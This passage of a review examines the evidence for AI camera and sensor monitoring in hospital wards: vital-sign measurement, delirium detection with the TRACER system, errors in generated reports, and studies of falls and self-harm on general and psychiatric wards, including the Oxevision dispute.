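Whether such gaps matter depends on what the camera replaces. Nurses on the Eindhoven heart surgery ward measure vital signs three times a day, and the developers want the camera to take over this routine (Gardenier, Cramer and van Est, 2025, *Promoting User Involvement to Foster Technological Citizenship in the Digitizing Healthcare Domain*). A camera that gave one breathing rate a minute for 59% of the day would produce about 850 readings, compared with the nurses' three. The length of the gaps also matters, because if a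 patient lies facing the wall all night, the camera may give no reading for longer than the usual interval between manual checks.

The Eindhoven team has also taken the camera to that ward. According to the Dutch research register Onderzoek met Mensen, the ward study compares the camera with a smart patch on the patient's skin and examines whether it reveals deterioration earlier than the conventional early warning score, which nurses calculate from their manual checks. Veeva's *Image based remote monitoring in cardiac surgery patients* lists 60 participants and excludes anyone unable to give written consent, which probably rules out many confused patients, who may be among the hardest to measure. The team does not appear to have published the results yet. In March 2026, IO+'s *Smart camera eases pressure on nursing staff* reported that the system was still in development, although the researchers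 had tested it on "hundreds of patients".

### Agitation, delirium and pain

Software that detects agitation is difficult to test because the human assessments used as a reference are infrequent and subjective. Nurses in intensive care usually score agitation on a scale, based on how the patient behaves and responds. *Research progress in agitation early warning monitoring and new technologies* cites a survey in which only 29.3% of patients had a standardised assessment within 24 hours of admission. If a camera flags a patient at 3 a.m. and the last assessment was at 10 p.m., there may be no way to tell whether the camera was right.

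The review describes one small intensive care study that used cameras and wearable sensors. Patients with delirium differed from the others in facial expressions, limb movements and posture. Their surroundings also differed, including noise, light at night and the number of visits. This suggests that a camera could pick up useful signs. But a difference between groups does not show that software can tell whether a particular patient has delirium. Some of the differences may come from the care around the patient. If software learned to associate delirium with a brightly lit room, for example, it could fail on a ward with different lighting.

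Some of the review's more impressive numbers for video monitoring come from sensors other than cameras. One study of care-home residents used location and motion sensors to predict falls, delirium and urinary infections, with a sensitivity of 88% to 91% and a specificity of 71% to 88%. Another used sensors in the homes of people with dementia to recognise agitation and other abnormal behaviour with up to 80% accuracy. The review also discusses a pain index based on variations in heart rhythm. None of these results is evidence that a camera detects agitation, delirium or pain.

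Some newer measurements are still only planned. A trial on a cardiothoracic surgery ward, listed on the trial website Syfrah, will test whether cameras can measure oxygen saturation, eye movement, paleness and body movement. It will also compare the algorithm's detections with clinical confirmation, and measure the accuracy and coverage of pulse and breathing readings under different conditions.

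### Why the cameras fail

In Eindhoven, poor light was the only thing that limited the colour camera's pulse readings in 18 of the 35 recordings. When the researchers kept only the brighter periods from these recordings, 97.3% of readings were within five beats per minute of the ECG, but about a fifth of the time had no reading. An infrared camera can take over in the dark, but its software has to discard readings when the patient moves. Software for colour video can separate the pulse from movement by comparing red, green and blue, whereas the infrared camera records only one channel. The infrared camera also depends on a lamp. In two recordings somebody moved or unplugged the lamp or the whole trolley, in others the lamp did not point at the patient, and in one a blinking light in the room disturbed the signal.

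**Blocked views and blankets.** The Oxford team had to discard about 17% of its video because of blocked views and privacy. If the face is hidden, the Eindhoven software may lose the breathing rate as well as the pulse, because it locates the chest by finding the face and looking directly below it. Blankets hide the body, move when the patient does not, and have edges that produce abrupt changes in brightness, which can distort the measurement of movement. Ocuvera's software filters out some blanket movement for this reason. Patients and nurses also block the view on purpose. In Eindhoven they can pull a cord to cover the cameras for privacy while the system keeps running, but somebody then has to remember to uncover them.

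When a nurse helps a patient, the nurse's arm can make the two of them look like a single shape in a depth image, and Ocuvera's software must then identify which part is the patient. A patient can also look like two separate objects if she moves her head and feet before her trunk. In uncertain cases, the software is designed to keep following the patient if she may be trying to leave the bed. The Eindhoven software finds the two most likely faces and chooses the one nearer the centre of the picture, which can go wrong when a visitor leans over the bed.

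**Skin tone.** All the patients in the Eindhoven intensive care study had one of the two lightest of the six Fitzpatrick skin types. The study could not show how well the camera measures pulse in darker skin, where the colour signal is weaker. Lukas Dekker, a cardiologist on the project, told IO+ in 2026 that the cameras still had difficulty with darker skin. Breathing measured from chest movement should depend less on skin tone, but that also needs testing. Average accuracy in light-skinned patients is a poor guide to how the system will perform in a hospital with a more diverse population.

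**New rooms and patient groups.** LookDeep's cameras stood on mobile carts, so their height, distance and angle varied from room to room. The researchers mapped this variation and concluded that the software worked well despite it, but did not report separate scores for different camera positions. The Eindhoven researchers would have preferred to mount their cameras above the bed, where staff would block them less often, but could not alter the intensive care rooms. Arthur Bouwman, an anaesthesiologist on the project, told IO+ that the team has to adapt its model for each patient group.

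**New cameras and software.** LookDeep compared five successive versions of its software and found that detection improved, but a hospital may be running a different version from the one in the published results. Changing the camera can also cause problems. Ocuvera had to replace its depth camera when Microsoft stopped making it. The new camera's narrow mode cut off the corners of the picture, and when Ocuvera simulated this on its old video, all of its main accuracy measures fell significantly. The company chose the wide mode instead and corrected the distorted picture. Even then, in a silent test on hospital patients, the new camera was more likely to register movement where there was none. Ocuvera fixed this and other problems, then ran the camera for hundreds of patient-days before it was satisfied.

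Ocuvera's software also had a rare fault in which it misidentified the bed's position and kept the wrong position for long periods, even after several days of normal use. The fault almost never appeared in the company's usual tests because they used short clips. Ocuvera now makes the software find the bed again after 30 seconds without movement, and as of 2020 it had not seen the fault since making that change.

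## What do models that combine video with patient records add?

A camera can show that a patient is lying still, but explaining why often requires her drug records and nursing assessments. Researchers have begun to build systems that use both video and records, mostly for intensive care. The best documented is Stanford University's *TRACER* (Durante, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which answers questions about a patient's stay better than simpler methods do but handles brief events poorly. There is no evidence yet that any such system helps staff at the bedside.

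### Why video needs the records

An intensive care patient who hardly moves between 2 and 3 a.m. may be asleep, sedated or becoming dangerously ill, and these can look the same on video. If her medication record lists a sedative at 1:50, sedation becomes the most likely explanation. A recent score on the nurses' agitation and sedation scale shows how responsive she was. If she has had no sedative and her blood pressure is falling, someone should check on her.

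Restlessness is just as ambiguous. *Harnessing the Power of Technology to Transform Delirium Severity Measurement*, by Raghu, Nalaie and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic, describes a project to measure delirium from video and records together. The project excludes patients with acute brain injury, alcohol withdrawal or a drug overdose because they behave much like patients with delirium, but a system in daily use would have to cope with them.

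Delirium attracts particular interest because staff often miss it. Raghu and colleagues cite estimates that up to 70% of cases go unnoticed in routine intensive care. Nurses give the standard bedside test, the Confusion Assessment Method for the ICU (CAM-ICU), only at intervals. *Risk Stratification for ICU Delirium using Pervasive Ambient Sensing Information* (2026) notes that the test identifies delirium only after it has begun. According to Durante and colleagues, the quiet form, in which patients move less, is the most common in intensive care and the one that intermittent tests most often miss. A camera can film the patient between tests, but the software needs the patient's records to tell whether a sedative explains the stillness.

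Combining images with text seems to help in diagnosis. The systematic review *Do Multimodal Vision-Language Models Enhance the Medical Diagnostic Process?* (Eauchai, Otálora González and colleagues, 2026) found that models given both consistently outperformed models given only one. The review did not cover ward monitoring.

### How TRACER works

The Stanford team used recordings made between 2021 and 2025 in eight intensive care rooms, each with two cameras. A day of video from both cameras is about 57 million tokens, the units in which a model processes text and images. The Gemini models the team used can take in about one million tokens at a time, so TRACER condenses the video in stages.

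In the first step, a vision-language model receives a one-minute clip from each camera as 60 frames, one per second. For each clip, it answers "yes", "no" or "unable to identify" for each of 15 actions, including grabbing medical equipment, turning the head, moving the legs to stand or walk, and contact with a clinician. It also writes a caption of one or two sentences. An action counts as present if the model detects it from either camera. This recovers actions that one camera cannot see, but it also keeps false detections from either camera.

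"Unable to identify" counts as "no". The team's most-used model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, gave this answer once in 29,775 test labels and never in a sample of nearly 199,000 labels from the wider recordings. That seems too rare for hospital video, in which staff and bedding often hide the patient. A "no" may therefore mean that the patient did not move or that she was hidden from view.

Every hour, a language model writes a report that combines that hour's labels and captions with the drugs that staff gave. The model's instructions require a time for every event and forbid it to infer sedation, pain or intent. The report can show a sedative dose next to a drop in movement, but the reader has to decide whether one caused the other.

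An agent, meaning a language model that can use other software tools, searches for answers to users' questions. It can read the hourly reports, count the minutes with a given action, search the drug and nursing records, or send a minute of the original video to a vision-language model with a specific query. One test question was when a patient had used a smartphone in bed for about ten minutes with no staff in the room, and which drug followed within 45 minutes. The agent could find the period from the labels, check it on the video and look up the drug. It can take up to 25 such steps.

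The team did not train any of the models on patient data, so other hospitals can use the published instructions and code without receiving Stanford's records.

### How well it recognises actions

Durante and colleagues tested nine vision-language models on 397 hand-labelled one-minute clips from 26 stays. The best, Gemini 3.5 Flash, got 84.8% of the labels right, compared with 77.7% for always giving the more common answer for each action. Gemini 3.5 Flash had a positive predictive value of 78.3% and a sensitivity of 61.0%, so it missed about four in ten labelled actions. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which is much cheaper to run, missed nearly half. Four small open-weight models, which a hospital could run on its own computers without sending video elsewhere, missed between 65% and 87%.

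A larger share of the detections would probably be false in normal use, because the team chose clips with more activity than usual. The published figures imply that about 27% of the correct labels were "yes" and that the best model's specificity was about 94%. If only 10% of the correct labels were "yes", about half of the detections would be false at the same sensitivity and specificity.

These models also struggle with fine movements in other settings. *The Potential and Limitations of Vision-Language Models for Human Motion Understanding* (2025) tested them on videos of 51 stroke survivors and 29 healthy people doing rehabilitation exercises. The models could classify broad activities from a few frames. But they estimated how much exercise a person had done no better than a baseline that did not use the video, and they could not reliably score the person's impairment.

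### How well it answers questions

For the other test, the team wrote 144 multiple-choice questions about two patients, whose stays produced 264 hours of video. TRACER answered 76.9% of them correctly with Gemini 3.5 Flash. With Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite it scored 61.0%, compared with 49.3% for the best simpler method using the same model. That method put the patient's records and 475 still frames from the whole stay into a single prompt.

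Nearly all the questions had five options, so random guessing would score about 20%. But some wrong options were easy to rule out, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 39.3% without any patient data. The results varied greatly with the evidence that a question required:

| Evidence needed | Questions | Gemini 3.5 Flash, no patient data | TRACER with Gemini 3.5 Flash | TRACER with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Best simpler method with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
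|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video, under 5 minutes | 33 | 37.0% | 54.5% | 36.4% | 34.5% |
| Video, 5 to 30 minutes | 16 | 32.5% | 75.0% | 52.5% | 30.0% |
| Video, over 30 minutes | 61 | 51.4% | 80.7% | 63.7% | 48.9% |
| Records only | 26 | 21.5% | 99.2% | 96.2% | 83.8% |
| Video and records | 8 | 27.5% | 72.5% | 45.0% | 40.0% |
| All | 144 | 39.3% | 76.9% | 61.0% | 49.3% |

TRACER did worst on questions about brief events, such as which piece of equipment staff removed from the patient at a given time. With the smaller model, it scored only about two points higher than the simpler method, which had one frame every 12 to 21 minutes. Because these questions gave the time, the difficulty seems to be seeing the event. When Gemini 3.5 Flash remained the agent but the smaller model examined the video, the score on brief events fell from 54.5% to 35.8%, while the score on long periods hardly changed.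 This is a serious weakness for patient safety, since a fall or a pulled-out tube takes only seconds.

The records helped mainly with questions about the records. Access to them raised the Gemini 3.5 Flash agent's score on record-only questions from 38.5% to 100%, but its score on questions about long periods of video rose only from 70.5% to 71.1%. On the eight questions meant to require both sources, the agent scored 72.5% with the records alone and the same with the video added, though eight questions are too few to show whether video helps.

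Two patients are also too few to show how well TRACER would work for others. The best version answered 88.5% of the questions correctly for one patient and 68.9% for the other. In the test, the agent had to choose an answer to every question. The clinical version can reply that the evidence is insufficient, but the team did not test how accurately it does so.

### Why the delirium comparison is not a diagnosis

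The team also labelled about 60,000 camera-hours of video from 280 patients, of whom 53 had at least one positive CAM-ICU test during their stay and 227 had none. It measured purposeful activity as the share of minutes in which a patient used everyday objects, exchanged objects with someone, gestured, or moved their legs to stand or walk. The median was 5.3% of minutes for patients with a positive test and 14.6% for the others. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 1.3 × 10⁻⁸).

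But the groups overlap. A quarter of the patients with a positive test were active in more than 11.8% of minutes, and a quarter of the others in fewer than 9.3%. The published test statistic corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.75, so a patient with delirium would be less active than a patient from the other group only about three times in four. The activity measure is useful for research, but a hospital could not use it to diagnose individual patients.

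Factors other than delirium may also have contributed to the difference. Patients who tested positive had more assessments showing deep sedation (5.0% against 2.0%) and longer stays (a median of 4.6 days against 3.1), although a similar share of each group had been on a ventilator. Staff were in physical contact with the patients who tested positive more often, so they may have blocked the cameras more often. Some patients in the other group may have had delirium that the tests missed.

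The comparison pools each patient's whole stay, so it cannot show whether activity dropped before, during or after the delirium. A warning system would need to detect a drop in activity beforehand. The result is also not evidence for combining video with records, because the activity measure came from video alone.

### Have clinicians used these systems at the bedside?

Staff could use TRACER to ask questions about past recordings, such as how active a patient had been overnight when a doctor was starting a shift. It did not send live alerts, even if a patient was climbing out of bed. Durante and colleagues left alerts out because intensive care staff already suffer from alarm fatigue. They showed TRACER to intensive care nurses and doctors and used their comments to improve the design, but did not test whether it changed their decisions or their patients' care.

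A University of Florida system is designed to alert staff during care when a patient's risk score for delirium or deterioration passes a threshold. It calculates the scores from patient records, video, wearable devices and room sensors. In *An Iterative, User-Centered Design of a Clinical Decision Support System*, Davidson, Ray and colleagues (2025) showed pictures of the interface to ten intensive care clinicians, only one of them a nurse. Some called the system a "second set of eyes" between routine checks. They wanted each alert to go to the right person, and warned that requiring staff to respond to high scores could lead to unnecessary tests or treatment. Their opinions can inform the design, but the study did not test accuracy or patient outcomes.

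Researchers on the Mayo Clinic project assess each patient for delirium four times a day, which gives them a much better reference than most studies have. They had enrolled 150 of a planned 400 patients by March 2025. They plan to follow this with a randomised bedside pilot with 30 participants, in which some nurses will receive a delirium score with suggested actions. The pilot will mainly test whether people find the system usable and acceptable, and is too small to show whether it helps patients. Another planned study, listed in Veeva's *Exploring the Use of AI Assisted Video Monitoring to Predict Accidental Events*, will combine intensive care video with noise levels and vital signs. Neither project appears to have published results from bedside use.

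Cameras can also help fill in patient records. The software in *A Hierarchical Computer Vision Pipeline for Physiological Data Extraction from Bedside Monitors* (Chau, Le and colleagues, 2025) correctly read 99.1% of 12,002 values from photographs of monitor screens in a Vietnamese hospital, though reading numbers from a screen is much easier than interpreting a patient's behaviour. *An Efficient Interaction Human-AI Synergy System* (Zhao, Cao and colleagues, 2025) added a language model that answers doctors' spoken questions about such readings, but demonstrated it in a simulated intensive care unit.

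### What happens when the records and the video disagree

Records can also mislead a model. *Vision-language models for human motion understanding*, the journal version of the stroke study, explains that these models convert images and text into tokens and pass them to the same language model. This design does not ensure that the image will outweigh the text when they conflict.

In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) had models classify chest X-rays as normal or abnormal. When they paired X-rays with text from a patient with the opposite diagnosis, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 18%. Guessing between two answers would score about 50%, so the model was following the wrong text. Its accuracy was 82% when the researchers swapped the X-ray and kept the correct text, and 83% with no X-ray at all. Irrelevant text did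 much less harm, with five unrelated reports reducing its accuracy only from 86% to 84%.

The experiment did not involve ward video, and newer models may do better. But the same thing could happen if a nurse recorded a patient as calm at 10 p.m. and the video showed the patient pulling at a tube at 3 a.m. TRACER is partly protected because the model that labels each minute receives only the video frames, though the models that write the reports and answer questions do receive text from the records.

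### Errors in generated reports

A single-purpose detector can miss an event or send a false alert. A model that writes text can also describe something that did not happen, which researchers call hallucination. In an example from *Dr.V* (2025), a model states that a person threw a bag when the video shows the person putting it on a table. *Exploring Hallucination of Large Multimodal Models in Video Understanding* (2025) also counts errors in the timing and order of events as hallucination. *Logi-PAR* (2026), which proposes a rule-based way to recognise patients' activities, warns that vision-language models produce plausible but false descriptions of what patients do.

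Durante and colleagues checked ten of TRACER's hourly reports, five for each patient, and found 153 verifiable claims. The underlying data supported 129 of them, or 84%. In 12 of the 24 errors, the times only partly matched. Three claims were misleading about how much the patient had moved, and three were false claims that an action had not occurred. The other six were claims that staff had given no medication in an hour when the record listed some, a mistake that appeared twice in each of three reports. When a report named a drug, the dose, route and time were always correct.

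The 84% probably overstates how well the reports match the video. The researchers checked claims about movement against minute-by-minute labels produced by another model, not against the video itself. If that model missed a movement and the report described the patient as still, the claim counted as supported. They also acknowledge that checking claims cannot reveal what a report leaves out.

Verma (2026) found that most errors in AI-written intensive care notes had little or no potential for harm. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* describes a study that found clinically significant errors in both AI-written and human radiology reports. But errors in a report on overnight video may be harder to catch, because the reader was probably not in the room, whereas a clinician can often check a note about her own consultation from memory.

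A nurse who answers a false alert can see at the bedside that nothing is wrong, but someone reading a model's false statement about what happened at 3 a.m. has to open the clip to discover the error. Software can look for some of these errors, for example by asking a model the same question several times or having another model check the answer, as *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes. But repeating the question won't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time.

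TRACER's interface lets the reader click on a time in an answer and go straight to that minute of video, so a claim that something happened is quick to check. Claims that nothing happened take much longer to check, because somebody has to watch all 18 minutes of video to confirm that a patient lay still for that long.

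## Do patients come to less harm when the systems are in use?

There is no convincing evidence yet that patients come to less harm when the systems are in use. Several hospitals report fewer falls after installing cameras or similar sensors, but most of them only compared the same ward before and after installation. The most detailed study of an AI camera system recorded too few falls to show whether the system helped. On psychiatric wards in England, studies link Oxevision to less self-harm, fewer assaults and fewer falls, but the studies are small and the manufacturer's employees worked on several of them.

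### How an alert could prevent harm

An early alert can prevent a fall if someone reaches the patient in time, but an alert after a fall can only shorten the patient's time on the floor. Lee and colleagues cite research in which staff responded faster to falls when they had AI-assisted video. One study on their reference list links real-time video detection to less time on the ground in homes for people with memory loss.

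How many falls a system can prevent depends on how often someone responds in time, as well as on detection. Suppose a system detects 95% of the bed exits that would end in a fall, and someone arrives in time after half of the alerts. The system can then prevent at most 47.5% of these falls. Improving detection to 99% would raise that maximum by two percentage points, whereas arriving in time after 70% of the alerts would raise it by 19.

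Staff may not respond to alarms as the designers expect. The review *Nurse-led fall prevention programs in acute care settings* describes a study of pressure sensors on a British hospital ward, where researchers watched how nurses responded to pager alarms. Technical problems, staff shortages and workload often kept the nurses from responding as intended, and the nurses disagreed about how well the sensors identified patients at risk. Cameras might solve some of the technical problems, but they would not solve the staff shortages.

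### Falls on general wards

The Korean cancer ward switched on its camera system in January 2022. Lee and colleagues left out that year, to allow for staff getting used to the system, and compared admissions from 2020 and 2021 with those from 2023 and 2024. They matched the two groups on age, sex, number of diagnoses and days on the ward.

| | Before the system | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 3,002 | 3,002 |
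| Falls | 20 | 17 |
| Falls per 1,000 patient-days | 1.286 | 1.017 |
| Falls with injury | 4 | 6 |
| Falls with injury per 1,000 patient-days | 0.257 | 0.359 |

The fall rate was 21% lower with the system, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The odds ratio, which is the odds of a fall with the system divided by the odds without it, was 0.823, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.445 to 1.617. The data therefore fit anything from the odds of falling dropping by more than half to their rising by more than 60%.

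When the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients, including their scores on a standard scale of fall risk, the odds ratio rose to 1.476 (0.649 to 3.596). This reversal is surprising because more patients had high risk scores in the camera period, so adjusting for the scores should have made the system look better. Missing data may explain it, because the analysis left out the 22% of admissions that had no score. That left only 24 of the 37 falls, so the adjusted result is even less certain than the unadjusted one.

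The evidence on injuries is weaker still. Six of the 17 falls with the system in use caused injury, compared with four of the 20 before it, an odds ratio of 2.135 with an interval from 0.396 to 12.925. One or two falls with a different outcome would have removed most of the difference, so this does not show that the cameras made falls more dangerous.

Researchers would need to record roughly 580 falls in total, about 16 times as many as on this ward, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true reduction of 21% at the usual level of statistical significance.

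The same system detected 99.7% of falls in a performance test by South Korea's Telecommunications Technology Association, and generated an alert about a hundredth of a second after each detection. This is compatible with the weak result on the ward, because the system detects postures such as lying on the floor, and even perfect detection would often come too late to prevent a fall. Faster help after a fall is a more plausible benefit, but the hospital's records did not include nurses' response times. The published test results also omitted specificity, so they do not show how many false alerts the nurses received.

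The before-and-after comparison has further problems. The earlier period fell in the Covid-19 pandemic, when the hospital restricted family visits and moved infected patients to other wards. Staff may also have taken more care because they knew about the new system, although leaving out the first year should have reduced this effect. But cameras may reveal falls that would otherwise have gone unreported, which would hide some of the benefit. The ward generally did not admit patients with severe cognitive impairment or limited mobility, who might have more to gain from monitoring.

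At least one author is affiliated with the research centre of GeomexSoft, which makes the system. This would be a stronger reason for doubt if the study had reported a clear benefit.

A newspaper report, Arbetet's *Ny AI-lösning hjälper Christoffer i vården*, makes much more dramatic claims about a ward for digestive and kidney patients in Uppsala, Sweden. It says the ward recorded 57 falls in 2024 and only isolated incidents after it installed AI sensors in the ceiling in November 2025. Unlike the ward's earlier alarm mats, the sensors send an alert before the patient gets up. Cristoffer Eriksson, the assistant nurse who led the project, said staff now reach a fallen patient within seconds, whereas previously someone could lie on the floor for an hour.

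Chance alone is unlikely to explain a drop that large, but there was no comparison ward, and the report gives neither the number of patient-days nor an exact count of falls since installation. The ward also sought a solution because it had many falls. If 2024 was an unusually bad year, falls would probably have decreased somewhat anyway. Changes in patients, staffing or reporting could also have contributed. Arbetet describes the device only as a "puck" that registers movement, so it may not be a camera.

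According to Health Data Management's *Emory expanded AI fall alerts to five hospitals* (2026), Emory's nursing and digital teams reported that one pilot unit had fewer falls, and fewer falls with injury, after it introduced VirtuSense's LiDAR system. Emory then extended the programme to five more hospitals. VirtuSense's founder estimates that the sensors can detect signs of movement 30 to 60 seconds before some patients get up, which would give staff more time than most bed-exit alarms do.

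But nursing leaders and the digital team also changed how staff used the system during the project, so the sensor may not have caused all of the improvement. Emory Healthcare (2025) announced that it was installing the sensors alongside virtual nursing, in which nurses help care for patients by video. On a unit that gets both, either one could reduce falls. Emory also said that further expansion would depend on the results of the first installations. This is sensible, but it means that a hospital is likely to expand from, and write about, the units where things went well.

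### Virtual sitters with and without AI

Virtual sitters may have a better chance of preventing falls than software that recognises a patient on the floor, because they can notice restlessness and speak to the patient before she gets up. Lee and colleagues summarise two studies of sitters who worked without AI, with mixed results. In one, by Hogan Quigley and colleagues, falls dropped from 3.93 to 3.37 per 1,000 patient-days and falls with injury from 0.95 to 0.89, but the researchers did not report whether the changes were statistically significant. In the other, by Ergai and colleagues, falls with injury dropped by 39% in six months, from 0.648 to 0.394 per 1,000 patient-days, but total falls did not change.

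The most impressive result comes from Tyransky and colleagues, who reported 59% fewer falls, fewer sitter hours and less work for bedside nurses in a programme that combined sitters with AI. The software showed the sitter when a patient's centre of gravity shifted, which may have made it easier to watch several patients at once.

The difference between this 59% and the 14% reduction in the study by Hogan Quigley and colleagues may not be due to AI, because the studies covered different patients and staff, and the hospitals may have had different problems to begin with. To measure what the AI adds, a hospital would have to compare similar patients watched by sitters with and without the software's cues.

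An older pilot may have been too small to show whether monitoring prevents falls. Advisory Board (2017) reports that 98 patients had no unassisted falls between August and October 2015 while software and a technician watched them. Patients under standard care had 4.06 unassisted falls per 1,000 patient-days. If the monitored patients were observed for an average of four days each, about 1.6 falls would be expected at that rate, and the chance of seeing none would be one in five even if monitoring made no difference.

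### Controlled trials and care homes

Studies with a comparison group are less encouraging than the hospitals' own reports, although many tested other types of sensor. *Digital Healthcare Approaches for Fall Detection and Prediction in Older Adults*, a systematic review of research in hospitals and care homes, found nine studies that counted falls. Most hospital trials of pressure sensors found no significant difference in falls. Only one of the nine, by Holmes and colleagues, found a significant reduction, averaging 1.6 fewer falls a month.

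According to the review, the evidence does not confirm that detection systems reduce falls or injuries, but this does not show that they don't work. The best estimate was a 44% reduction in injuries in one study and a 60% increase in another, but neither was precise enough to rule out no effect. In care homes, some depth-camera studies recorded no falls, while other trials found slightly, but not significantly, more falls with a detection system. As with the 2015 pilot, a small study can record no falls by luck.

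*Falls and Nursing Workload in Hospitalized Older Adults With Delirium* (Eichenbrenner, Glaser and colleagues, 2026) compares radar that detects bed exits without recording video with a pressure mat beside the bed. Room availability determined which system each patient on a delirium unit in Basel received. Running both systems in the same period avoids many of the problems of a before-and-after study, but assigning patients by room availability is more open to bias than assigning them at random. Comparing two alarms also cannot show whether either is better than no alarm.

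### Oxevision on psychiatric wards

The fullest assessment of Oxevision comes from the Lampard Inquiry (2026), a public inquiry into the deaths of patients under mental health services in Essex between 2000 and 2023. The inquiry asked two statisticians at the University of Oxford, Christl Donnelly and Maria Christodoulou, to examine 45 papers. Their June 2026 report found "only limited and cautious support" for using Oxevision and related systems on mental health wards, and no strong independent evidence that they improve safety. Neither statistician knew of any randomised trial of Oxevision on such wards.

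Their testimony on 23 July covered the main studies of patient outcomes, three of which came from Coventry and Warwickshire Partnership NHS Trust.

**Assaults.** One study covered 31 patients on a men's psychiatric intensive care ward, over the year before the trust installed Oxevision in 12 bedrooms and the year after. Assaults and the use of fast-acting sedation after them both decreased overall, but the drop in bedroom assaults was not statistically significant. If the cameras caused the improvement, it should have been clearest in the bedrooms, although the numbers may have been too small to show it. The study had no comparison ward. Two of its authors worked for Oxehealth, and another employee helped to compile and analyse the data.

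**Falls.** A study of two dementia wards in one hospital compared 12 months before installation with 22 months after it. The review *The technological frontier in fall management for older adults with dementia* reports that night-time falls dropped by 48% and emergency department admissions by 68%, but the study had no comparison group. Hours of enhanced one-to-one observation also dropped by 71%. The researchers did not analyse this further because the trust had changed its policy during the study, which could also have affected other outcomes.

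The study of self-harm had a better design, because it compared one men's ward and one women's ward that used Oxevision with control wards that did not. It reported statistically significant relative reductions of 44% in bedroom self-harm and 48% in the use of ligatures in bedrooms.

However, self-harm on the Oxevision wards fell by only 22%, which was not statistically significant. The rest of the 44% came from the control wards, where self-harm increased. Since the Oxevision wards' rate fell to 0.78 times its earlier level, and this ratio was 0.56 times the control wards' ratio, the control rate must have risen by about 39% (0.78 ÷ 0.56 ≈ 1.39). Attributing the full 44% to the cameras assumes that self-harm would have risen by the same 39% on the Oxevision wards without them.

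Chua and colleagues argued in a separate article that this comparison exaggerated the effect, and Donnelly and Christodoulou thought the criticism was fair. Donnelly said that a consistent rise across many control wards would have made the 22% reduction more impressive. With so few control wards, the rise could have come from a change in patients or from chance. The trust also chose which wards got the cameras, so they may have differed from the control wards from the start.

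### The meta-analysis and the dispute over it

In 2026, Kekic and colleagues published a meta-analysis of incident reports from six NHS mental health trusts. A meta-analysis combines results from several studies or sites, which can reveal an effect that each is too small to show. This one covered self-harm, falls, assaults, physical restraint and rapid tranquillisation. Kekic and colleagues described a "promising association" between the system and fewer safety incidents, and called for studies with stronger controls.

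It extended a 2023 paper that the journal had retracted. Some of the authors had listed Oxehealth as their employer but had not declared this as a conflict of interest. The reviewers did not know about the connection because the journal hid authors' names and employers from them. Kekic disagreed with the retraction on behalf of all the authors.

The statisticians object that the 2026 version assumes that Oxevision has the same true effect everywhere and that results differ between sites only by chance. The researchers did not formally test this assumption. If the effect depends on the type of ward or how staff use the system, the combined result will look more precise than it should. Pooling also does not remove problems that the original before-and-after comparisons share. In 2024, Griffiths and colleagues reviewed 32 studies of surveillance technology on mental health wards. They judged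 the data too varied to combine and the evidence of benefit insufficient.

On the website where it published *Lampard Inquiry July 2026 hearings about vision based monitoring (Oxevision/LIO)* (2026), Stop Oxevision, a campaign group that opposes the system, links to a paper reporting a meta-analysis. According to the paper's title, the meta-analysis found no statistically significant association with four of five measures of patient safety. That would undermine any claim of a general improvement in safety, though a non-significant result does not prove that there was no effect. The remaining measure also needs caution, because if a system had no effect on five independent measures, there would still be a 23% chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5% level.

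At the Lampard Inquiry, Fiona Scolding, the barrister for Oxehealth (now trading as LIO), suggested in her questions that clinicians often rely on observational studies, that a randomised trial is unethical when a treatment clearly works, and that mental health services have too few beds for large studies. She also pointed out that manufacturers often fund clinical research.

Donnelly agreed that observational studies are common and useful, and that companies often take part in research, but said that safeguards such as blinded analysis and independent monitoring should then protect against bias. The ethical objection applies only if compelling evidence of benefit already exists, and the statisticians had not found any. Christodoulou suggested that the studies may be small more because of how researchers design mental health research than because of the number of patients. The meta-analysis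 supports her point, since six trusts supplied data for it.

About a third of the papers the statisticians reviewed involved a conflict of interest at the time. The statisticians did not notice a systematic bias in the results, but they had too few comparable studies to detect one reliably.

The dispute also concerns how Oxevision affects the time staff spend with patients. All four economic papers examined predicted savings, and all four declared conflicts of interest. One model assumed a 20% decrease in one-to-one observation on acute wards, but the confidence interval ran from a 36% decrease to a 13% increase. A model for psychiatric intensive care estimated savings of about £72,000 per ward per year, which fell to £1,140 when the researchers left out the uncertain change in one-to-one observation. A journal retracted another of the papers on 15 July 2026, partly because its authors had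 lacked access to some of the clinical data behind their model.

If one-to-one observation does decrease, patients could be better or worse off. Donnelly said they might sleep better with fewer interruptions, or might feel that nobody was watching over them properly. A model that counts every lost hour of observation as a saving gives the same result in either case.

### What a convincing trial would measure

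At the Korean ward's rates, it would take about 250,000 patient-days in each group to record the 580 or so falls needed to detect a 21% reduction. A full 30-bed ward would take 23 years to provide that many patient-days. Hospitals could record enough falls sooner by working together and studying patients at higher risk. They would probably need more patient-days if they randomised whole wards, because patients on the same ward share staff and routines.

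Randomising wards is still probably the most practical choice, because nurses who work with the system in one room may change how they work in the next. Donnelly also described trials in which one group gets the new system early and the other gets it later. A stepped trial extends this to several start dates, assigned in random order. Every ward eventually gets the cameras, which may make hospitals more willing to take part, and researchers can compare wards with and without them in the same month. The researchers should publish their analysis plan before they see the results, and the analyst should not know which wards had the system.

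The trial should count falls by the same independent method in both groups. If it counted them from video on the camera wards and from incident reports elsewhere, the cameras could appear to cause falls when they had only detected more of them. Injuries confirmed by a scan or treatment are harder to miss than falls, but rarer. On psychiatric wards, the trial should count self-harm throughout the ward, not just in bedrooms, because patients may harm themselves in places the cameras do not cover.

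The trial should record when each alert went out, when somebody reached the patient, whether the patient had already fallen, and, if so, how long they spent on the floor. Health Data Management similarly recommends that hospitals track response measures alongside falls and injuries. If staff arrived sooner but falls did not decrease, the alerts may have come too late or for the wrong patients. If staff arrived no sooner, the problem might be staffing or too many false alerts.

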